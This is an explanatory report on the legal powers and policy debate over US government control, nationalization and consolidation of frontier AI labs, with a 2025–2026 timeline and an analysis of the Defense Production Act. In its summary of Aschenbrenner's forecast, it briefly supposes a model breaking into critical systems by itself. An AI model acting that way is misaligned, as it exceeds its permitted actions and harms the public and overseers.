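# United States government control of frontier AI developers: legal powers, first steps and the likelihood of consolidation

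## What it means for the state to control an AI developer

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States has a handful, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its research arm, Google DeepMind) and xAI, all privately owned. State control means the government's ability to decide what such a company trains, releases, sells or refuses to do, whoever owns it. Between June 2025 and December 2026, the federal government bought the companies' models, asked to test new ones before release, tried to shut one company out of federal work, barred foreigners from two of that company's models for up to eighteen days, and discussed owning shares. How much further it can go depends partly on statutes that Congress wrote for the Korean War and for foreign sanctions, and partly on what companies, courts and Congress will accept.

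### What a government could take hold of

A lab has several things worth controlling, and some are much easier to take than others. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the company's help.

Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Developers depend on a few large cloud companies for much of that capacity, so a government could exert control over a lab through the companies that supply its computing power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that Amazon's cloud arm alerted officials to a possible weakness in an Anthropic model in June 2026, and suggests that cloud providers may end up acting partly as regulators.

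Staff are the hardest part of an AI developer for a state to take over, because they can quit. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Much the same risk applies in the United States, where the government has far less leverage over companies than Beijing does.

The government could also seek control over a developer's decisions and money. A developer decides when to release a model and to whom. It also writes the terms of use, which set out what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's two red lines for national-security work were mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A tax or a block of shares would give the government a claim on the developer's current or future profits. How much control a government needs depends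 on its aim. Controlling the release decision may be enough to keep a model away from an adversary, but a government that wants a new model built to order needs the developer's staff to be willing to build it.

### Nationalization, soft nationalization and consolidation

Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets to government ownership. Soft nationalization is growing government control over a company that stays in private hands. Consolidation means bringing frontier development under one government-directed program or a few government-directed companies. The government could do this without owning anything, by pooling the labs' research under contract. It could also buy a stake in every lab without consolidating them, by leaving them all to compete.

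Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They describe a consolidated future as a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. In their "Light-Touch" scenario, private companies carry on with limited intervention. They doubt that this can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. How a central project would bring in the existing ones is on their list of open research questions. They argue against both scenarios, so their descriptions lean toward the dangers.

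Soft nationalization is a loose label for the wide range of arrangements in between. The Cairo Review treats it as already underway and counts a 2023 reporting requirement among the early steps. By that standard, US banks and drug makers would also count as softly nationalized, and would have for a long time. Naming the specific things the government can now do is more informative than using the label.

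### A ladder of control

Seven rungs cover most of what has happened and most of what people fear, from the least intrusive to the most.

1. Information. The developer has to tell the government what it is building. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for directing private industry toward national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results.
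2. Testing before release. Government evaluators try a model before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary version, with early access of up to 30 days, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).
3. Purchase. The government becomes a customer and gains a customer's leverage. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with four labs, each with a ceiling of $200 million.
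4. Restriction of sales. The government forbids the developer to serve certain people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, the company's own foreign employees included.
5. Compelled work. The government orders the developer to do a job. An example would be an order to adapt a model for the military, and to do so before serving commercial customers.
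6. Part ownership. The government holds shares, as it does in the chipmaker Intel.
7. Full ownership. The government buys or seizes the whole company, and its weights and data centers become public property. The Cairo Review judges the United States not close to this, though it points to a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and reads it as an early sign of contingency planning.

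The ladder ranks these measures by how far the government reaches into the company, but it is a poor guide to the order in which they happen. The Cairo Review expects control to grow in stages, starting with visibility, then conditional permission for training runs and releases, then classified development work and government-directed computing capacity, with outright takeover only if all that fails or a crisis hits. So far, officials seem to have used whatever means were most readily available. The Pentagon was buying from the labs almost a year before the order on early testing. President Trump suggested government shareholdings three days after that order, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models a week later.

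A position on the ladder is also a bad guide to how much control the government has, because ownership and control don't always go together. The government had a great deal of control over Anthropic on June 12, 2026, although it held no shares in the company and no seat on its board. A government letter that arrived that day concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning off both models for every customer.

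In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI had proposed giving the United States a 5% stake, worth roughly $42.6 billion by the figures that Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes from CNBC. A 5% shareholder ordinarily can't decide anything alone, because the other shareholders can outvote it. Half the votes would give the government much more control, and Tom's Hardware describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont as seeking 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies. Even a small stake might change how officials behave, though not necessarily toward stricter control. A government with a stake would lose money if a release were delayed, so, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

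### Powers to compel, restrict, exclude and own

The upper rungs rely on four kinds of power. The government can compel a company to act, restrict what it does, exclude it from federal purchasing or own it.

A restriction is the easiest form of control to obey and enforce, because the company only has to stop and anyone can check whether a model is offline. Compulsion has a practical limit, whatever the statutes allow. It requires skilled work from people who may not want to do it, and a judge would struggle to tell a research team that has failed from one that has not tried.

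The government can exclude a developer by buying from someone else, as any customer can. Officials can go further by making a formal finding about a supplier. A supply-chain risk designation, for instance, lets agencies keep a company out of government systems and contracts altogether. Ownership gives the government votes and a share of the profits, and with enough votes it can replace the managers instead of giving the company orders from outside.

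One statute can grant more than one of these powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977 for use against foreign threats, includes the verbs "direct and compel" as well as "prevent or prohibit". Chief Justice John Roberts went through the act's verbs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs. The act applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

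Officials can also use one kind of power to get the result of another. A threat to exclude a company or restrict its exports may lead it to do work that nobody had the authority to order. The Cairo Review expects policymakers facing a lab that refuses certain uses to consider procurement, export controls, security classifications and priority orders under the Defense Production Act. It therefore helps to distinguish what the government formally did in any episode from what it wanted.

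### The legal starting point

A president cannot give a private company orders merely because the matter is urgent. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel-seizure case, that the authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Officials who compel or restrict a lab must therefore be able to cite the statute or constitutional provision that authorizes them to do so.

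The government can also make informal requests, which need no statutory authority. In June 2026, Nextgov reported, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after conversations with officials, and said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models, regardless of the formal rule. The law restricts informal requests much less effectively than orders, and a company that complies voluntarily leaves a court with nothing to review.

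Where the government does rely on a statute, the statute is often decades older than the technology and its wording broad. The major questions doctrine is the rule that courts want clear words from Congress before they read a vast power into such a law. In the summary of the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022), the Supreme Court has rejected a claim of authority under the doctrine when two things are true:

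- the claim concerns an issue of vast economic and political significance;
- Congress has not clearly given the agency power over that issue.

Two pandemic cases show the scale involved. The Court struck down a federal eviction moratorium that covered at least 80% of the country and had an estimated economic impact of tens of billions of dollars. It also blocked a workplace rule on vaccination and testing that, in its view, intruded on the lives of more than 80 million people. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine", the Court also considered that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. But in 2007 the Court rejected the argument when the Environmental Protection Agency used it to claim that it had no authority over greenhouse gases from cars. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has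 never clearly explained how large a question must be, or what counts as clear authorization.

Six Supreme Court justices agreed in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but there was no majority for applying the major questions doctrine to emergency statutes. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the doctrine and wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to it. They also counted it against the government that no president had used the act for tariffs in its half century of existence. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough and did not apply the doctrine.

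For AI, the application of the major questions doctrine will depend largely on how much power the government claims. Using an old statute to put the whole industry under federal direction would look major by any of these measures. A letter about two of one company's models is a harder case, although at least the same three justices might count its novelty against the government. The doctrine does not block powers that Congress has clearly granted, and it has little bearing on the government's ordinary purchasing decisions.

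### Timeline, June 2025 to December 2026

- June 16, 2025: The Pentagon awards OpenAI a $200 million contract, as Dawn's *OpenAI wins $200m contract with US military* (2025) reported.
- July 14, 2025: The CDAO announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- August 2025: The government takes a stake in Intel, one of two corporate stakes that Techdirt criticizes.
- February 20, 2026: The Supreme Court rules that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.
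- February 27, 2026: Trump orders an end to Anthropic's government contracts, and OpenAI reaches a Pentagon deal hours later, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*.
- March 2026: A federal judge blocks parts of the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, Nextgov reported.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the executive order on voluntary early access, by the date in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).
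- June 2, 2026: Sanders announces a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026).
- June 5, 2026: Trump speaks of government stakes in AI companies, in remarks that Techdirt quotes from The New York Times.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department sends Anthropic the letter on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as an official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
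- June 26, 2026: The government lets about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI announces its limited GPT-5.6 release, Nextgov reported.
- June 30, 2026: The Commerce Department ends the restrictions on both Anthropic models, as Digital Policy Alert records.
- July 2, 2026: The Financial Times reports OpenAI's proposal of a 5% government stake; Axios describes the talks as very preliminary.
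- August 2026: A federal court in California finds a parallel designation of Anthropic unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.
- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).
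- December 4, 2026: Congress has three major proposals to regulate frontier AI before it and has passed none, by the count in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

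## Three expectations: takeover, steering without ownership, and limited control

By July 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts with four labs, AI policy researchers had been arguing for at least a year about how far government involvement would go. Some expected a takeover, in which frontier development would move into one project under federal direction. Others expected steering without ownership, in which the labs would stay private while officials gained more and more say over them. A third view, limited control, is that Washington should mostly leave the labs alone, or that it will gain little by intervening.

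People in this debate often confuse forecasts with recommendations. Someone can expect a government takeover and still dread it. If 2028 ends without a government AI project, any forecast of one by then will have been wrong, but a recommendation to build one could still be right.

### The forecast of a government project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential forecast of a government takeover. He predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* on the future of AI, that the US government would have some kind of AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Aschenbrenner expected it to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and he thought it absurd to expect the government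 to leave something so powerful to a startup.

In his account, the government gets involved out of fear. Models get visibly better each year until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Then a model does something frightening, perhaps helping a novice make a bioweapon or breaking into critical systems by itself. Discovering that Chinese spies had got into the labs could have the same effect. By 2026 or 2027 officials are scared, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

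Aschenbrenner expected officials to be slow to act. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. The full-scale effort began only that December. The response to Covid followed the same pattern much faster. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in charge seemed worried, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. If Aschenbrenner is right about this pattern, years of inaction are weak evidence of what the government will do once it is alarmed, which also makes his forecast hard to disprove before its deadline.

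He predicted consolidation, with nationalization only as a possibility, which is milder than the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" suggests. He thought the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, and the Pentagon might deal with that venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). Researchers might end up on the military's payroll, but he did not think this was necessary. He also expected companies to return to civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

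Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but he also gave reasons for wanting a government project, and he thought one of them, security, was sufficient by itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case more bluntly, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a more careful finding from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. The government can help without taking over, for example by guarding a data center it doesn't own. But the protection Aschenbrenner had in mind included extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and a company that accepts all of this gives up a good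 deal of control over its workforce.

Aschenbrenner's other reasons concerned command and safety. He argued that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon in existence, the conservative choice is to put it under the institutions that already control the armed forces rather than let a chief executive command it. He also argued that competing labs would find it hard to slow down together when a new model looked dangerous, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to proceed cautiously. Situational Awareness treats the project as inevitable but leaves open whether the government would run it competently. No such project existed in December 2026, though the period in which he expected one had more than a year left.

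A broader argument for the same conclusion does not depend on superintelligence. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that whenever a dual-use (civilian and military) technology alters the relative power of states, they bring it under government authority. Grogan reads the Pentagon's move against Anthropic in February 2026 as the latest example. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* extends the point to the major democracies, arguing that their governments will not accept private autonomy once AI affects military power or national security.

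That may well be right, but the government can have authority over a company without owning it. The Federal Aviation Administration has authority over Boeing, which is still a private company with shareholders and a civilian business. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, objects that most military technologies did not develop the way the bomb did. It asks which hard step in building AGI the United States could stop China from repeating. The software that people build around a model to make it more useful is a poor candidate, because a few engineers at the author's startup made an effective version in a few months. If there is no single secret to protect, there is much less reason for a secret project, and control over chips and data centers matters more.

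The government could also end private frontier development by controlling chips, without taking over any company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might work under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Under the act, the president can make companies accept contracts for national defense and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government AGI project could use both powers to claim most of the country's advanced computing capacity. OpenAI or Anthropic would still own its weights and be free to train a new model, but would lack the computing capacity to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible de facto ban on frontier training outside the project. She adds that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts, and she takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI.

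### Proposals to take the labs over

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to seize the labs and pay their owners nothing. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs now hold. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) answered that the issue is sovereignty, that the public must win it, and that the DPA can be the means.

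He had explained how the lever might work a year earlier, in November 2025, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. AI executives and their allies in Washington say that AI is vital to national security, and the plan uses that claim against the industry. If the investment bubble bursts and the companies ask for public money, the government can agree that AI is too important to fail, and therefore too important to leave with its present owners. It could then set contract prices just short of confiscation, put companies into receivership and give the military operational control of their data centers.

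Ackerman concedes that the DPA may not allow outright nationalization, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and he saw little political support for the idea in 2025. To address the legal problem, he proposes a new statute and, if necessary, a larger Supreme Court. The plan's biggest weakness is probably that it depends on a crisis, because the government has much less leverage over a lab that can pay its bills.

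In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalization only if the companies fail financially. They think failure is a real possibility because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, while open competitors give away models that are only slightly behind. If the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders would turn the research and product side into something like the existing national laboratories and run the data centers like water or electric utilities, under local or regional ownership. They want publicly accountable models and less duplication among rival training runs.

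Advocates of a takeover hold nearly opposite views of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in because AI will work too well. Schneier and Sanders call artificial general intelligence a fanciful goal and expect the business to fail. Ackerman wonders whether the labs are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. A financial crash could therefore lead to a takeover as easily as a technical breakthrough could. After a crash, the government would inherit weak companies instead of powerful ones.

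### Steering without ownership

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, published an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast. It expected national security concerns to keep growing and officials to respond by adding controls over the labs one after another, a process it called soft nationalization. The group said it was not advocating any of these measures.

It gave several reasons to doubt that the United States would build a Manhattan Project for AI. Officials would fear that a single national effort would remove the competition that had put American labs ahead, and since the 1980s policymakers of both parties have tended to trust private firms over direct government management. The AI industry was also far larger than nuclear physics was in 1940, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth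 over $1 trillion and were building their long-term plans around frontier models. A government that tried to separate the AI lab from such a company would destroy much of the company's value and face enormous resistance in court and in Congress.

Above all, the group thought a takeover was unnecessary. Washington cares most about particular uses of AI, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and about keeping the technology from China. It can address both concerns without owning a business that sells chatbots to consumers. On this view, Washington would resort to total nationalization only if lesser measures failed.

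The group described thirteen sets of measures, most of them running from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring and inspections to officials permanently stationed inside a lab, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at power plants. Control over customers ranges from requiring labs to disclose their largest customers to making a government agency the only distributor. Shareholding starts with a stake of perhaps 10% to 25%, can go on to a golden share, which carries a veto over major company decisions, and ends with a full buyout.

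Three invented scenarios show how officials might combine these measures. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with huge salaries, and the US government restricts where key staff may work and travel. In 2029, the government responds to intelligence about Chinese drone swarms by requiring the labs to do military work and putting its own representatives on their boards. It buys a company outright only in 2035, paying shareholders the going price for a biotech startup whose AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups.

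The group offered the scenarios as illustrations and did not call any of them likely. The underlying list of measures is easier to compare with what happened.

| What the group described in 2024 | The position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government contracts for AI work | The Pentagon signed four labs in July 2025 |
| Early official access to new models | Trump asked for it in June 2026, on a voluntary basis |
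| Limits on who may use a model | The Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, and lifted the last limits after eighteen days |
| Required military work | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |
| Government shareholding | OpenAI proposed a 5% stake, and talks were at a very early stage in July 2026 |
| Licenses for AI development | Congress had passed no law requiring them |
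| Full acquisition of a lab | The government had not acquired one |

The list has covered the government's interventions well, but a list this long would cover almost any intervention. The forecast of how control would grow could more easily have been wrong, and its record is mixed. Officials adopted several tools within about a year and left the labs in private hands. But control did not only increase, because the limits on foreign users later ended.

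The group also expected pressure to come mainly from foreign threats, but the sharpest conflict of early 2026 was between the Pentagon and an American company over contract terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to invoke the act if the company did not give way by that Friday. In the end, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The group's thirteen sets of measures did not include exclusion from federal purchasing, perhaps because the group was thinking about how a government might seek more from the labs rather than do without one of them.

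Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar forecast shortly afterwards. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said that government control of the technology did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", but that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. Altman has an obvious interest in both claims, since a partnership would bring OpenAI business and leave it independent.

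A good objection to soft nationalization is that it assumes officials will keep treating AI as an ordinary, if very valuable, industry. Lawsuits and stock-market losses seem prohibitive if the government only wants a better supplier, but they might not stop a president who believed that superintelligence was a year away and that a private lab was about to lose control of it. Convergence Analysis answers mainly that politicians take superintelligence much less seriously than AI researchers do, and that this gap could take three to five years to close. In the meantime, politicians would try milder measures, and the results would affect whether they went further. Soft nationalization is therefore a plausible forecast for the next few years but a weaker guide to the eventual outcome.

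### The case for leaving the labs mostly alone

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against full government ownership of AI developers and also against equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", which he regards as a softer form of nationalization. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He wrote this recommendation in June 2026, when senators and administration officials were openly discussing public stakes, and he doesn't predict that they will hold back.

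He begins with innovation, arguing that in a market many firms try different things and find out what works, while a government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. Some of today's leading developers were unknown to the public a few years ago, and officials with a stake in the existing companies would have less reason to welcome newcomers.

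The argument about cronyism has better evidence. The economist Alfred Kahn warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies in it. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence over the board was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help consumers, and he worked with Congress and the administration to do so. In July 2026 Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former mayor of New York, attacked government stakes in AI over the conflict of interest that Axios had pointed out, and predicted that it would lead to "cronyism" (Fortune, 2026).

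Thierer's most distinctive argument is that, because people ask AI models about politics, history and the news, an official who can put pressure on a developer can influence what its models say. R Street Institute gives two examples of officials using similar influence outside AI. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Neither case involved an AI model, but they suggest that officials use a special share when they hold one, and that some will use regulatory power against speech they dislike. The objection applies to steering as much as to ownership, because officials can apply pressure through any license or contract that a lab badly needs.

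Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose its competition with China because China will steal whatever the private labs invent, while Thierer worries that the United States would invent less under government direction. Both could be right, but Thierer's article does not address the theft of model weights, and general taxes and rules seem unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service. Defenders of limited control need an answer to the risk of theft, and the natural one is for the government to help with security while leaving release decisions and product design to the companies.

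### What happens when staff can leave

There is also a practical argument for expecting limited control, which starts from the fact that a lab's staff can quit and does not rely on a preference for free markets. A former technical worker at a frontier lab, jhallard, makes this argument in detail in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Anthropic dispute of February 2026. The piece sets aside the legal questions and assumes that a determined government will get its way.

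Nobody has a complete formula for training a frontier model, so a lab depends on the unwritten knowledge of a fairly small number of researchers. In California, non-compete agreements can't keep them in place, and many are rich enough not to need the job. They are also hard to replace by spending money. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had still not caught back up with the leading labs.

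The essay then describes a hypothetical dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon first forces access to an existing model on its own terms, but within a few months that model falls behind the best ones. It then obtains the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance requests because Anthropic trained it to. The Pentagon demands a version without those refusals. Anthropic replies that no such product exists and that nobody can specify it properly. The government wins the legal fight, and the company takes twice the usual time to deliver the altered model.

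By then, employees have stopped working late and begun writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and each departure forces a reorganization that slows other teams. Investors price in the risk of seizure, which makes it harder for the company to raise money for the computing capacity it has already promised to buy. The government provides loan guarantees and asks for board seats, security clearances and more reporting in return, all of which slow the work further. Customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

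This is a thought experiment, and its author says that much of the detail will prove wrong. No lab has been through the whole sequence. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic out of federal work instead of compelling it to retrain a model, so the 2026 dispute did not test what staff would do under orders. The individual steps are believable, though. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) similarly complains that plans for government-run AI tend to assume more money is enough to recruit and keep experts. Lockwood considers the workforce the biggest obstacle to such plans.

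Supporters of a takeover have responded to the concern that staff would leave. Schneier and Sanders accept that staff unhappy with civil-service pay will go elsewhere, but point out that private labs might no longer be able to pay more. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to join out of duty in what would feel like wartime. The risk of losing staff is also a stronger argument against coercing a single company than against consolidating the whole industry. Researchers who leave Anthropic can join another American lab. If a government project had taken most of the country's advanced chips, however, the remaining labs would have little to offer them, and they would have to join the project, change careers or move abroad. Those who joined only because they had no good alternative might not do very good work.

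The most serious counterargument comes from jhallard. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people falls apart under pressure, but the labs are trying hard to automate their own research. With 15 executives overseeing largely automated research, a lab looks more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government has decades of practice managing. The government could influence the executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability, and it might get control simply by waiting, which the essay calls "nationalization by patience". If so, the practical case for limited control will weaken as AI improves. Thierer's case would not, because he objects to what officials do with power once they have it.

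### Where the three expectations part

The disagreement comes down to seven points, some about law and some about incentives. Events since 2025 have partly tested several of them.

1. Compulsion. Ackerman thinks the Defense Production Act could give the state near-confiscatory control over the labs. Convergence Analysis treats required military work as something officials would reach for under serious pressure. On the staff-flight argument, the government could win the right to give the order and still receive a late and mediocre model.

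2. Restriction. Steering depends heavily on the power to limit who may use a model and for what. The doubt is how far existing law stretches, and in particular whether powers that Congress aimed at foreigners can shut a model off at home.

3. Voluntary ties. Aschenbrenner expects "voluntary" cooperation to end in a merger, while Convergence Analysis expects contracts and partnerships to leave the companies separate. Thierer expects firms to cultivate officials in order to win protection from rivals. It matters a great deal whether the contracts signed since 2025 gave the government a say in what the labs build, or just the use of what they had already built.

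4. Punishment for refusal. Grogan takes the action against Anthropic as proof that the state will assert its authority. A defender of limited control would want to know what it cost the company. If a lab can refuse the Pentagon, lose its federal business and stay at the frontier, the government's hold over it is fairly weak.

5. Ownership. Ackerman would take the companies without payment, and Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, would settle for half. Convergence Analysis thinks officials can get most of what they want without shares. Thierer thinks even a small stake would corrupt the government's judgment, which implies that it would have real effects.

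6. Courts. Ackerman relies on judges deferring to claims of national security, as they often did after 2001, and would change the Supreme Court if they didn't. Convergence Analysis counts the law among the main obstacles to a takeover. The supporters of limited control need courts that will rule against a president during a dispute over national security, and that will do it quickly enough to help the company.

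7. Politics. Aschenbrenner's forecast needs a shock strong enough to override the usual American reluctance to put industry under the state. Soft nationalization needs only a steady supply of smaller worries. Limited control needs Congress and the president to hold back even when voters are frightened or angry, and it needs the companies themselves not to invite the government in.

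## Can the Defense Production Act force a developer to work for the government?

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the government can almost certainly make an AI developer serve the Pentagon ahead of its other customers. It is much less clear that the government can make the developer drop its conditions of use, and less clear still that it can make the developer train a different model. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported experts' warnings that nobody had yet tested such tools on frontier models.

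Congress passed the act in 1950 with seven titles. The harshest, Title II, let the president requisition private property for national defense. Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that Congress let that title expire in 1953. A president who wanted to seize a lab's data centers or model weights today would have to find the authority elsewhere.

Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I covers orders to companies, Title III covers financial help, and Title VII contains definitions, a power to gather information and rules for voluntary agreements. Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and emergency preparedness, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the act to hire translators during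 Superstorm Sandy in 2012, and the Biden administration used it during the 2022 baby formula shortage.

Free-market critics dislike this growth. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. But the act has already been used for goods like baby formula, so a developer would struggle to argue that military AI falls outside it altogether, and would have better arguments about what officials can demand.

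### Priority, compelled contracts and allocation

Title I's main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511, contains three powers.

Officials routinely use the DPA's priority power, and nobody seriously disputes it. It lets the president require a company to fill national defense contracts before any others. If an arms manufacturer needs copper for such a contract, its suppliers must deliver that copper before they fill civilian orders. The Conference Board notes that the Pentagon puts a DPA clause in nearly all of its eligible contracts and has used the priority power for the B-2 bomber and Air Force One. The Pentagon also uses it for software and IT services. Applied to an AI developer, priority would put the government at the front of the queue for the same model everyone else gets, according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota.

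The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a defense contract by any company capable of doing the work, even an unwilling one. But the statute grants this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a company could use that wording to argue that officials can reorder its work but not change the kind of work it does. The provision also excludes contracts of employment, so researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI could still resign if their company were ordered to do the work.

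Allocation is the broadest of the three. It lets the president decide who gets a company's goods, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions. Under the statute, the president judges what national defense requires. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. If the government wanted most of the country's advanced chips for an AI project, as Hastings-Woodhouse imagined, it would rely mainly on this power.

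Accounts differ on how much officials have used allocation since then. The Conference Board wrote in 2025 that no one had invoked allocation since the Cold War. Rozenshtein reports that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, says that officials have barely used it since the Korean War. In July 2026 President Trump invoked the act to let the Commerce Department restrict exports of critical minerals recovered from used products, according to IANS' *Trump Invokes Defence Act for Critical Minerals Control* (2026). Telling companies where they may sell looks more like allocation than like putting some orders ahead of others, so officials may be starting to use the power again.

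Congress required the president to make two findings before officials control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that it is a "scarce and critical material" essential to national defense. The second is that there is no other way to meet defense needs without badly disrupting normal civilian distribution and causing appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on Title I as a whole. The statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, so the Pentagon doesn't need them when it orders a model for its own use.

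The condition may also have a gap for AI, because it refers only to a "material". Advanced chips clearly count, but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, so officials could argue that they may allocate it without making any findings.

### How a rated order works

A rated order is one that a company must fill before unrated orders. The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. Part 700, sets out the procedure.

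1. Rating. The buyer marks the order DO or, for a few programs of the highest national priority, DX. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of everything unrated. The order must also have a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the regulation applies.

2. Answer. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. If it rejects the order, it must give its reasons.

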